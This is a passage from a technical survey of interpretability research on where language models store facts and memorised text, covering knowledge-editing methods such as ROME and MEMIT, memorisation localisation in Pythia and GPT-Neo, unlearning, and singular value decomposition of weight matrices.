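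One reply is that tracing shows which vectors carry information about the answer during a computation, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights will alter the answer. Hase and colleagues favour this interpretation, but they still credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, which is on average the best place to edit.

The other reply is that an edit can work in a layer that didn't store the fact. All layers add to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition from one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. ROME chooses $v_*$ by its effect on the final prediction with all the other layers in place, so it finds a vector that produces "Paris" despite whatever those layers add in favour of "Seattle". Hase and colleagues sum up the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find it surprising, because later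 layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones and freely swapping layers damages a model. Meng and colleagues, however, had cited evidence that changing the order of layers does little harm.

If overriding a fact is this easy, a successful edit is poor evidence for where the fact was stored. Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact has the same consequence. Writing a fact into layer 18 shows that the layer can hold it, but the original could have been in layer 12 or in several layers at once.

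### Locating facts in newer models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still names causal tracing as the localisation step behind ROME, MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit, which restricts each update to protect existing facts. The survey considers localisation a useful but incomplete first step in analysis. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) is more critical, describing causal tracing and integrated gradients as often imprecise.

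The same broad pattern appears in quite different models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) applied tracing to ordinary language models and to masked diffusion models of the same size, which fill in blanked-out tokens over several steps using the text on both sides. In Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and their diffusion counterparts, LLaDA and Dream, the early-to-middle MLP layers had a strong effect at the subject's last token, though the peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Early attention also had a smaller effect in Qwen and in Dream, which started from Qwen's weights. Choe and colleagues similarly found that removing early attention outputs does unusual damage in Qwen models.

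The best token position for edits matched the tracing results, but the best layers only partly overlapped with them, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying them out. They edited 500 facts in a batch, so this comparison concerns averages and doesn't test whether tracing predicts the best layer for an individual fact.

### Rephrasings and linked facts

The high scores on CounterFact are partly due to its short answers. Park and Jo found that 20,534 of its 20,877 new answers were a single token long with Llama 3's tokenizer. In the KAMEL dataset, about five-sixths of the answers had two or more tokens. Edits became less reliable as answers got longer, and the decline was much steeper in the diffusion models than in ordinary ones.

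Edits also work less well when they are tested with instructions. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested sequences of up to 40 edits this way, with several facts edited about the same subject. The paper's own method, RoSE, had an overall score of 64.9 per cent after 40 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its score fell from 67.3 per cent after 20 edits to 59.2 per cent after 40. Facts about the same subject may be especially hard for methods like ROME, because the key identifies only the subject and all the facts have to share it.

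A change to one fact should also change others. If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would be in France and its local currency would be the euro. *SUIT* (2025) tested this on RippleEdits, a benchmark of these consequences, using 100 single edits about well-known subjects. The table below gives accuracy (out of 1), with SUIT's own editing method in the last column.

| Test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
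|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow logically from the edit | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Combining the edit with another fact, first test | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| Combining the edit with another fact, second test | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Other names for the subject | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The newer methods carry an edit over to other names for the subject, but they get only a fifth to a quarter of the edit's logical consequences right. We would expect this if an edit mostly changes what the model writes when the subject comes up. Facts that depend on the edited one have their own stored associations, which the edit doesn't change.

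Edited models fail some two-step questions because of the order of their layers. To name the currency used where the Space Needle stands, the model has to find the country first. If an edited layer supplies the country too late, the layers that would look up its currency have already run. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) lists this among ROME's failures and proposes writing the same fact into several layers as a remedy. This raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, a relative increase of 96 per cent, which implies a rise from about 16 to about 32 per cent.

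Another approach is to edit the linked facts as well. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) tried this in Llama 3 8B on 200 questions of two to four steps. Its method scored a relative 9.4 per cent higher than the best existing one, and the lead grew from 6.3 per cent on two-step questions to 15.8 per cent on four-step ones. But the experimenters gave every method a list of the other facts in the chain that had to change, which someone correcting a model in practice would have to work out first.

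### Many edits in a row

MEMIT wrote its 10,000 facts in one batch. In real use, corrections would arrive over time, so each update would act on weights that earlier updates had already changed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. With both methods, the model's recall of neighbouring facts got steadily worse as edits accumulated. With ROME, the model forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as with MEMIT, and a single bad edit was more likely to break it.

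*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) links this collapse to the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. As repeated edits gradually disturb these directions, the model's general abilities decline and new edits succeed less often. The paper's remedy, REVIVE, protects these directions from each update, and it improved both general abilities and editing success in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

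*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies another remedy, lifelong normalization, which makes successive updates nearly perpendicular and limits their size, so they interfere less. Removing it made performance in Llama 3 8B collapse immediately. *HiEdit* (2026) learns to choose which layers to edit for each fact. In examples from Llama 3 8B after 20,000 edits, the model edited with HiEdit still gave the new answers for both early and recent edits, while models edited with other methods often produced broken text or lost the early edits.

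Editors can now make thousands of successive changes without severely degrading a model, which ROME couldn't do. Tests at this scale mostly check whether the model returns the new answers and keeps its general abilities, so they don't show whether it makes correct inferences from 20,000 new facts. Replacing a whole MLP, as Garcia and colleagues did in a one-layer model, avoids accumulating updates but requires a complete list of the facts to store.

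### Overwriting a fact and removing it

A ROME edit adds a component to the original weight matrix, so subtracting that component restores the matrix exactly. The edit changes only one layer, so anything the other layers store about the old answer remains. This helps explain why GPT-2 XL still gave Ottawa as Canada's capital in some sentences after a ROME edit had changed the answer to Rome.

If the old answer survives in the weights after an edit, that may not matter to someone who only wants the model to give an updated one. It matters much more in unlearning, where the purpose is to make a model forget something dangerous. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it from the weights.

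## Where verbatim training text is held

Some unlearning methods target text that a model can reproduce verbatim, such as a private address or a page of a novel. The weights responsible for a passage are harder to find than those responsible for a fact. A fact usually has a short answer, so an experimenter can trace how the model produces one token, such as "Seattle". To reproduce a passage, the model must predict dozens of tokens correctly in a row, and each one becomes part of the input for the next.

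### A chain of predictions

An extraction test counts a passage only if every token is right, so a small change in per-token accuracy has a large effect on the result. If a model predicts each token correctly 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 50-token continuation about 61 per cent of the time ($0.99^{50}$). If an ablation lowers per-token accuracy to 95 per cent, this falls to about 8 per cent. Most passages would then seem to be lost, although the model could still predict nearly every token in them.

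Verbatim recall in real models also breaks easily. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) started from a published list of passages that the Pythia models had memorised. Between 10 and 20 per cent of their samples failed the extraction test, although only a small fraction of the tokens were wrong. The researchers suspect that tiny numerical differences in hardware and software caused the failures.

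A model can predict some tokens in a recited passage without having memorised them. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training two copies of the same Pythia checkpoint on almost identical data. They repeatedly included a set of new passages in one copy's data and left them out of the other's. In the 160-million-parameter model, the copy trained without the passages correctly predicted about 25 per cent of the tokens that the other copy recited.

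They also looked for a point in the prompt that triggers the whole passage. They replaced one residual stream vector at a time, at each prompt token and layer, with a vector from unrelated text, and checked whether the next token of the passage changed. No single vector in the prompt determined the entire passage. Many tokens didn't change, especially later in the continuation, and these often depended on nearby text, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one. The test may understate how much the prompt matters, though, because a token that could be predicted from either of two prompt words wouldn't change when only one word's vector was replaced.

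Comparing two models token by token shows where memorised information is concentrated. If the training data contain "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", any competent model will predict "is", but only one that has learned the number will predict the digits. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) compares each token's log-probability with that from a reference model less exposed to the text, much as Morris and colleagues did for whole passages. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10 per cent of positions accounted for between 30 and 89 per cent of the more exposed model's total advantage over the reference model. The model may therefore have had to store only a few hard tokens in a passage and been able to predict the rest without memorising it.

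### Early searches

Some of the first experiments used image classifiers. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave a tenth of the training images wrong labels, which a network can reproduce only by memorising them. Changing the prediction for a memorised image typically required altering about five neurons or channels (a channel is the counterpart of a neuron in an image network), scattered across several layers. They also reset one layer at a time and retrained it on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the memorised wrong labels, so it did not need that layer's original weights to reproduce them. This was true even of the last few layers, where many researchers had expected to find memorisation.

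Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in text in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They used GPT-Neo 125M, a small model trained on a public text collection called the Pile, and found 442 paragraphs whose last 50 tokens the model could complete from the first 50. They calculated the gradient of the loss for each weight and found that more of the gradient was in the lower layers for memorised paragraphs than for others. The value weights of attention head 2 in layer 1 (counting from zero) stood out most.

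This head attends mainly to rare words. The correlation between its attention to a token and the token's frequency rank was −0.97. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email" in the prompt caused the model to get 45 of the 50 tokens that followed wrong. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest, but they did not test this directly.

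A large gradient shows that changing a weight would change the loss, but it is weak evidence that the weight stores the text. Such weights were still useful for editing. Fine-tuning only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients removed memorised paragraphs at least as well as fine-tuning all of them, with less damage to other paragraphs. Fine-tuning a random 0.1 per cent didn't work.

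It is hard to tell whether a method has found where a passage is stored unless the location is already known. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, therefore chose the location themselves. They trained only a small random set of MLP value vectors on a sentence about something new in 2021, then checked whether five localisation methods could find those vectors. In another test, they removed the neurons that each method linked to a passage learned in ordinary training. The methods ranked in the same order on both tests.

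When the 0.5 per cent of neurons picked out by the best method were removed from Pythia-6.9B, the model could no longer reproduce, on average, 57.7 per cent of a memorised passage's tokens. But the same neurons also mattered for other memorised passages, and no method could delete one passage without affecting others. The tests covered only MLP neurons, so they couldn't have found text stored in the attention weights.

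### How training writes and overwrites a passage

These searches all examined finished models. Eichin and colleagues instead followed passages through training, in six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they chose 128 sequences of 64 tokens, split evenly into four groups. A sequence counts as memorised if the finished model can produce its last 32 tokens from its first 32. *Recited* sequences are memorised and occur more than five times in the training data, while *recollected* sequences are memorised but occur at most five times. The other two groups contain unmemorised sequences with matching numbers of occurrences, as controls.

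Each training step changes the loss on a given sequence $x$, and the method divides this change among its causes. Let $u$ be the part of the weight update that comes from one source, such as another text in the batch, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged over the step. Since training subtracts $u$ from the weights, this source changes the loss by

$$-\Phi(x)\cdot u = -\underbrace{\|\Phi(x)\|}_{\text{sensitivity}}\;\underbrace{\|u\|}_{\text{update size}}\;\underbrace{\cos(\Phi(x),u)}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

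Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on $x$ changes when the weights change. Alignment is positive if the update helps the model predict $x$ and negative if it hurts. Suppose a passage has a sensitivity of 2, and its own appearance in a batch causes an update of size 0.01 with an alignment of 0.3. Its loss then falls by 2 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.006. If the other text in the batch causes an update of size 0.05 with an alignment of −0.06, the loss rises by the same amount, which cancels the improvement.

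Sensitivity and update size developed in similar ways in all four groups. Alignment separated them much better, as these results for Pythia-1B show:

| Group | Copies in training data | Alignment with the sequence's own update | Alignment with updates from other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | More than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative, and falling until the end |
| Recollected | Up to 5 | About 0.25 | Near zero |
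| Control, duplicated | More than 5 | About 0.18 | Near zero |
| Control | Up to 5 | About 0.18 | Near zero |

On average, training on other text pushes the weights away from what the model needs to recite a frequent passage, so the passage has to keep recurring to stay memorized. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, has a similar effect. Both effects are much weaker for recollected sequences, and Eichin and colleagues give this as the reason a few exposures are enough. But interference was just as low for the controls, so low interference can't be the whole explanation. Recollected sequences also align better with their own updates than the controls do.

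The differences appear within the first 1 per cent of training. Loss on recited sequences separated from loss on the controls by step 256, and loss on recollected sequences did so by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80 per cent of the memorised tokens. Its scores on a grammar test reached their first plateau at about the same time, so it doesn't seem to learn general rules before it memorises passages.

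At that step, a simple classifier using both the loss and the decomposition predicted which sequences the finished model would memorise with 90.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.4 per cent using the loss alone. The gap was wider in Pythia-6.9B, at 88.3 against 77.3 per cent. This supports the idea that the decomposition measures something relevant to memorisation, though with only 128 sequences, the smaller gap is a difference of eight correct predictions.

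Learning and forgetting were both concentrated in the lower layers. Most of the interference with recited sequences came from layers 0 to 3, and memorised sequences were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers and aligned best with their own updates there. The MLPs contributed more to this self-alignment than any other type of layer. They also have about two-thirds of the weights in each block, so they could contribute most even if memorisation were spread evenly. But size alone can't explain why their contribution was about twice as large for memorised sequences as for controls.

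Eichin and colleagues simulated one training step from each saved checkpoint, with the sequences added to a batch of other text. The measurements therefore show how a passage would have changed the weights if it had appeared at that point, not what happened in the original training run. Because the Pythia developers didn't release the optimiser's internal state, the simulation leaves out momentum and estimates the scaling of the updates from 256 other sequences.

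### Are recollected passages really memorised?

A passage with only a few exact copies in the training data may have many near copies. In a sample of text that Pythia-6.9B could reproduce verbatim, Huang and colleagues found that 94 per cent of sequences occurred at least once in every five million training examples. They sorted the rest by hand into four kinds: filled-in templates, slight variants of other text, regular patterns such as number series, and combinations of common phrases. The model could have produced text of these kinds without storing the particular passage.

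After training on a new passage only once, in a batch of 128, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite at most about 12 tokens of it. Larger batches gave shorter recitations, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, reached a similar conclusion from attention patterns. They trained small image-recognition networks to sort sequences by how three Pythia models attended to them. With recollection as a separate category, the score for the hardest category was 64.7 out of 100. It rose to 89.0 with three categories: text that isn't memorised, text that the model can largely *guess* from the prompt, and all other memorised text, which it has to *recall*. Three categories are easier to tell apart than four, but the three-category scheme still scored higher than the best four-category scheme after a correction for chance.

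Eichin and colleagues filtered out code and sequences with internal repetition, which should have removed many guessable passages. But they counted only exact copies, so some of their recollected sequences may be variants of common text. Such text might also be less affected by interference, because the same phrases keep appearing in other training documents. The measured differences in alignment therefore don't establish that the model stored a passage after training on it five times.

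### Removing a few weights, or a single head

To find which weights the finished models need for recitation, Eichin and colleagues summed each weight's contribution to lowering the loss on the 64 memorised sequences, then set the highest-ranked weights to zero. Training had changed the embeddings most, but zeroing embedding weights harmed performance on ordinary text as much as recitation, so they left the embeddings unchanged.

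In Pythia-1B, zeroing 0.02% of the remaining weights (at most about 200,000) brought the number of extractable sequences close to zero when the weights were ranked based on the first 2,000 training steps. With rankings from later in training, zeroing 0.002% (at most about 20,000) was enough. The smaller ablations changed loss on the control sequences by less than 0.1. Other methods for removing recitation, such as BalancedSubnet and curvature-based removal, select weights by different criteria.

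Most of the weights in this ranking were in attention layers, even though alignment had suggested the MLPs. The ranking method may explain the mismatch. It adds up contributions over all 64 sequences, so it favours weights that help with many passages over weights that store a single passage. It also ranks weights individually, so it could miss information spread across many weights in a large MLP matrix. The ablation shows only that recitation depends on the ranked weights, although Eichin and colleagues conclude that they have located the memories.

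They then zeroed attention heads one at a time in the three attention layers with the highest alignment. Removing head 0 in layer 0 left 5 recited sequences and 1 recollected sequence extractable out of 64. It also raised loss on the control sequences by about 0.25, or perplexity by roughly 28 per cent, so the head matters for ordinary text too.

A head whose removal stops nearly every recitation probably does something that all of them depend on. It may, for example, pass on information about earlier words that later layers use to recognise the text. The attention head in the Kenya example had a similar role. Early in training, the updates from different recited sequences also aligned, mostly in the lower attention layers, which again suggests a shared mechanism.

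The effect appeared in models with up to 1 billion parameters. In models with 1.4 billion or more, the same search found no single head with this effect. Larger models may have several heads that do the same job, or the important head may be in a layer that the search did not cover. Eichin and colleagues compare their result with the head in GPT-Neo. They say that Stoehr and colleagues fine-tuned only that head, but the earlier experiment fine-tuned high-gradient weights throughout the model.

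### Bypassing attention in late layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) had earlier found, in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, that recitation depends on attention in a model's later blocks. They tested two GPT-Neo and four Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. In one block at a time, they forced every position to attend only to itself, so that each head in that block wrote $W_O W_V x_i$ at position $i$ instead of a mixture from all positions up to $i$.

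In GPT-Neo 1.3B, applying this intervention to one of blocks 18 to 24 greatly reduced recitation and barely changed benchmark scores. Applying it to an early block also stopped recitation, but benchmark scores fell to chance. Results for the late blocks were similar in the Pythia models, although recitation fell less as the models got larger. Scores also dropped more on tasks that depend on the preceding text, such as predicting the last word of a story, than on multiple-choice reasoning.

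Menta and colleagues conclude that late attention is mainly responsible for memorisation, but their intervention can't establish this. It stops information from flowing between positions but leaves the value and output weights in place, where they still process each position's own vector. The researchers also didn't test the MLP layers. Because the model collapses when early blocks are changed, the experiment can't show whether recitation in particular depends on attention there.

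### Removing hundreds of heads

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed many attention heads at once, without first looking for those involved in memorisation. They gave every head a switch, froze all the weights, and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on the Wikipedia text of WikiText-103. In GPT-2 XL, this turned off 729 of the 1,200 heads. For comparison, they also removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results over five runs. The counts below are for 32-token prompts and 32-token continuations.

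| Model | Version | Heads left | Extractable sequences | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Original | 1,200 | 5,540 | 10.08 |
| | Selected heads removed | 471 | 473 | 9.16 |
| | Random heads removed | 471 | 330 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Original | 1,024 | 20,000 | 7.56 |
| | Selected heads removed | 628 | 2,875 | 7.32 |
| | Random heads removed | 628 | 4,326 | 18.30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Original | 1,024 | 20,000 | 6.90 |
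| | Selected heads removed | 650 | 3,500 | 6.73 |
| | Random heads removed | 650 | 4,751 | 17.20 |

Recitation in GPT-2 XL fell by 91.5 per cent, while predictions on Wikipedia text improved slightly. Random removal suppressed recitation even more but ruined the model's predictions. Selecting the heads therefore protected performance on WikiText but did not reduce recitation further. In the Pythia models, selecting the heads helped a little with both.

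A separate run removed 558 heads from GPT-2 XL, selected by their effect on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. This left 1,133 sequences extractable and accuracy almost unchanged at 61 per cent. The two runs switched off different sets of heads, and both greatly reduced recitation. It seems that recitation relies on many heads at once and that losing almost any large group of them interrupts it.

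The logit gap between GPT-2 XL's top two tokens fits this explanation. On memorised text, pruning reduced the gap from 7.68, which makes the top token about 2,200 times as probable as the runner-up, to 3.86, which makes it about 47 times as probable. On other text, the gap fell only from 2.02 to 1.76. The pruned model was therefore still more confident after memorised prompts than after other text, but the smaller gap makes it more likely to choose a wrong token somewhere in the next 32.

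The improved perplexity warrants some caution because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro evaluated each pruned model only on the benchmark they had used to choose its heads, although on a separate part of the data. Choosing which of 1,200 heads to keep fits the model to Wikipedia, and the pruned model may be worse at other things, such as recalling facts or using a long prompt. The random baseline for GPT-2 XL also has exactly the same extraction counts in the WikiText and LAMBADA experiments, although one removed 729 heads and the other 558, so at least one set of counts is probably a mistake.

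### Writing, retrieval and editing

The experimental results seem to conflict on whether memorised text is stored in lower or upper layers, and in MLPs or attention. Much of the conflict disappears once we distinguish between where training stores a passage, which parts of the model are needed to retrieve it, and which weights we can edit to suppress it.

| Experiment | What it measured | Where the effect was strongest |
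|---|---|---|
| Alignment with a passage's own updates (Eichin and colleagues) | Writing | Lower layers, especially MLPs |
| Zeroing one head (Eichin and colleagues) | Retrieval | First attention layer, in models up to 1 billion parameters |
| Bypassing attention (Menta and colleagues) | Retrieval | Upper layers, if the model is to stay usable |
| Removing hundreds of heads (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro) | Retrieval | No particular set of heads |
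| Fine-tuning high-gradient weights (Stoehr and colleagues) | Editing | 0.1 per cent of weights, with one low-layer head standing out |

A passage can leave its strongest trace in the lower MLPs and still need attention in the first and last layers to be recited. Dentan and colleagues explain the split between lower and upper layers differently. In their analysis, guessable text depended on attention in the lower layers, while text that the model had to recall depended on short-range attention in the upper ones. They suggest that the head in GPT-Neo mostly helps with guessing. Their explanation may be partly right, but Eichin and colleagues still found the lower layers most important after removing repetitive text. Attention patterns also can't show what the MLPs store.

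Huang and colleagues' paired models give more direct evidence about how training writes passages into the weights, since the two copies differ only in whether they saw the passages. The researchers transplanted the internal vectors that the exposed copy computed at one layer into the unexposed copy. This could make the unexposed copy produce the next one or two tokens of a passage, but almost never four. They then transplanted only the exposed copy's input to a layer and let the unexposed copy's weights process it. In most layers, more than half of the successful transplants still worked, so the exposed copy was largely using weights that ordinary training had already produced.

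The exceptions were MLP layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, where only about 30 per cent of the transplants still worked. Training on the passages had changed something in these layers. Like the training measurements, this result points to the lower layers, and it suggests that attention weights there also store some of the text. But the experiment used a 12-layer model with 160 million parameters, and even in these four layers part of the computation didn't depend on having seen the passage.

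Extraction tests can mislead most after a model has been edited. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 125M after unlearning with about 1,000 variants of each original 50-token prompt. Some variants started or ended at a different point in the passage, and others replaced a word with a similar one. The table gives the average number of tokens, out of 50, that the model still reproduced correctly with the best variant of each kind.

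| Unlearning method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Fine-tuning high-gradient weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Removing neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

With the first two methods, the share of passages that the model could recite in full rose from 22 to 56 per cent. Some improvement is expected from taking the best of 1,000 attempts instead of one, but a model that no longer stored a passage shouldn't recite all 50 tokens in any of them. Removing neurons suppressed recitation more reliably, although the model then often produced repetitive text. Eichin and colleagues tested only the original prompts, as did Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, so the passages their ablations suppressed may be recoverable in the same way.

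## Reading structure from the matrices alone

Causal tracing, ablation and extraction all run a model on text and measure what changes. An analyst can also calculate some of a weight matrix's structure without running the model. These results hold for every input, whereas an ablation covers only the prompts the experimenter chose. However, it is difficult to work out which parts of that structure the model ever uses.

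### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) picks one of the many ways to write a matrix as a sum of outer products. It requires the reading directions to be perpendicular to one another, and the writing directions too. It then orders the components by strength:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

The singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ have length one, and component $i$ reads from the input along $v_i$ and writes to the output along $u_i$. If the singular values $\sigma_i$ all differ, the decomposition is unique apart from signs. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries, and the sum of the first $k$ components is the rank-$k$ matrix closest to the original.

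For a simple matrix the components are easy to see:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 3\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared size is 9 + 1 = 10, so the first component accounts for 90 per cent of it. Suppose a rare fact has the key $(0, 1)$. Only the second component responds to that key, so removing that component erases the fact while preserving 90 per cent of the squared size. A singular value measures how strongly the matrix acts on a direction, not how often inputs point that way.

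SVD also mixes facts whose keys or values overlap. Suppose a linear associative memory has the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the values $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Its first singular component writes in the direction $(1, 1)$, the sum of the two values, and its second writes in the direction $(1, -1)$, their difference, so neither component corresponds to a single fact. If we drop the second, which has a fifth of the matrix's total squared size, both keys return $(0.8, 0.8)$ and the two answers become indistinguishable. SVD recovers stored associations only if the keys are close to perpendicular to one another and the values are too, but superposition lets them overlap.

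### Token groups and separate functions

In trained models, singular vectors were more readable than this example suggests. *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable* (Millidge and Black, 2022) ranked the vocabulary by each singular vector of GPT-2's OV and MLP matrices, as Geva and colleagues had done with MLP values. Many of the top tokens formed groups with a shared topic. Deleting one singular component mostly changed the scores of tokens related to its group. The deletions are better evidence than the groups themselves, since annotators also find groups in the token lists of random vectors.

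In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) asked how many singular components GPT-2 Small needs for tasks such as indirect object identification, where it has to complete "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" with "Jerry". They decomposed every QK, OV and MLP matrix, gave each singular component a switch with a value between 0 and 1, and trained the switches to turn off as many components as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original.

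| Task | Components removed | Accuracy before and after | Same prediction as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 79%, 70% | 77% |
| "He" or "she" | 96.8% | 77%, 75% | 86% |
| A number greater than the one given | 95.2% | Not reported | 33% |

The last result is weak, but several numbers can be correct in that task, and the pruned model may have predicted a different correct one. The components that survived pruning reproduced the original predictions much better than the largest components or random ones did under the same method. A component's size is therefore a poor guide to whether a task uses it, as in the example with 3 and 1.

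Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 6 of layer 9, an attention head that earlier work had linked to this task. Its first singular direction responds 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of a text than to any later one. The seventh separates names from actions, averaging +3.5 on words like "Mary" and −4.4 on words like "gave". The 28th responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. A single head can apparently do several jobs at once, which makes a whole head too large a unit for some questions. The matrices alone didn't reveal these roles. SVD supplied the candidate directions, but the researchers needed prompts to choose among them and work out what they did. They acknowledge that their method assumes, without proving, that singular directions are meaningful units.

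### When singular vectors match features

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, supply part of the missing justification. A feature here is a direction in the residual stream that represents a concept. They trained a toy model with one attention head and 20 features packed into 10 dimensions. The head had to attend from one token to another only if the first contained feature $x$ and the second contained feature $y$. After training, the head's QK matrix had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along $x$ and $y$.

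They proved that this has to happen under fairly general conditions. The trained QK matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors point along

$$u \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x, \qquad v \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y,$$

where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are the sums of the outer products of all features with themselves, for the attending and the attended token. ROME's reading direction $C^{-1}k_*$ has the same form. In both cases the inverse matrix turns the vector away from directions that other features or keys already occupy. If the features spread out evenly, $\Sigma_X$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the match is exact.

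When a head detects several pairs of features, its singular vectors can match those features only if the features are nearly perpendicular, because singular vectors are always perpendicular to one another. In the toy model, which had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, the features the head used became perpendicular to one another and to the rest during training, since overlap makes features harder to reconstruct. All 40 lined up with singular vectors, and more important pairs got larger singular values. If a head has more pairs to detect than it has dimensions, some features have to share singular vectors.

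Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. The attention score between tokens with vectors $r$ and $s$ splits into one term per singular component:

$$r^\top W_{QK}\, s = \sum_k (r \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot s).$$

If singular vectors match features, and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should account for most of the score. In Pythia-160M heads known to matter for the indirect object task, one to four terms were typically enough to explain why a head preferred one token to the others. This was not true early in training. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values also removed the effect, so it isn't a by-product of a few large singular values. The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values.

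*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to trace what causes a head to attend to a particular token. Each candidate signal is what one earlier part of the model writes along one singular direction of the head's QK matrix. The method removes the most influential signals until the head stops attending to the token. Most of the signals it found used a single singular direction. A language model then wrote a description of each signal, and another checked it against new text. By this test, 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. The test was lenient, since a description only had to fit the signal's strongest examples significantly more often than random ones. The largest model had the lowest share, which isn't encouraging, though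 three models are too few to establish a trend.

### Removing the small components

Deleting small singular components can improve a model, which was a surprise because the results above suggest that these components are important. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) introduced LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), which replaces one weight matrix with the sum of its largest singular components and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In GPT-J, cutting an MLP input matrix near the end of the model to about 1 per cent of its rank raised accuracy on CounterFact's true facts from about 13 to 24 per cent. The gain in Llama 2 was much smaller, about two percentage points. Most of the improvements came from cutting late MLP matrices, and cutting early ones usually made the model worse.

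To find out what the deleted components held, Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components of that matrix. On questions that LASER had fixed, the model tended to produce very common words such as "of", or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as another language when the question asked for a language. They suggest that the small components had been adding these responses, which outweighed the right answer.

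The facts that benefited most were those that appear rarely in the training data. This is almost the opposite of the example above, where the rare fact depended on the small component, but the two are compatible. GPT-J could give the right answer after losing nearly all of that matrix, so the weights that supplied the answer must have been elsewhere or among the few components that remained. The deleted components had been interfering with retrieval. LASER also searches for the layer and rank that work best on each dataset, so a large gain in one matrix doesn't show that small components are generally noise.

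### Grouping heads by the directions they share

Singular vectors describe one matrix at a time, but comparing matrices can show which heads could pass information to each other. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but each head has only 64, so its output matrix can write only within a 64-dimensional subspace. A later head's query, key and value matrices each read from a subspace of the same size. If the first head's writing subspace barely overlaps with the second's reading subspaces, little information can pass directly from the first to the second.

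Elhage and colleagues had compared heads by multiplying their matrices and measuring the size of the product relative to the sizes of the two factors. A few directions with large singular values can dominate this composition score. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, ignore the singular values and measure only the overlap:

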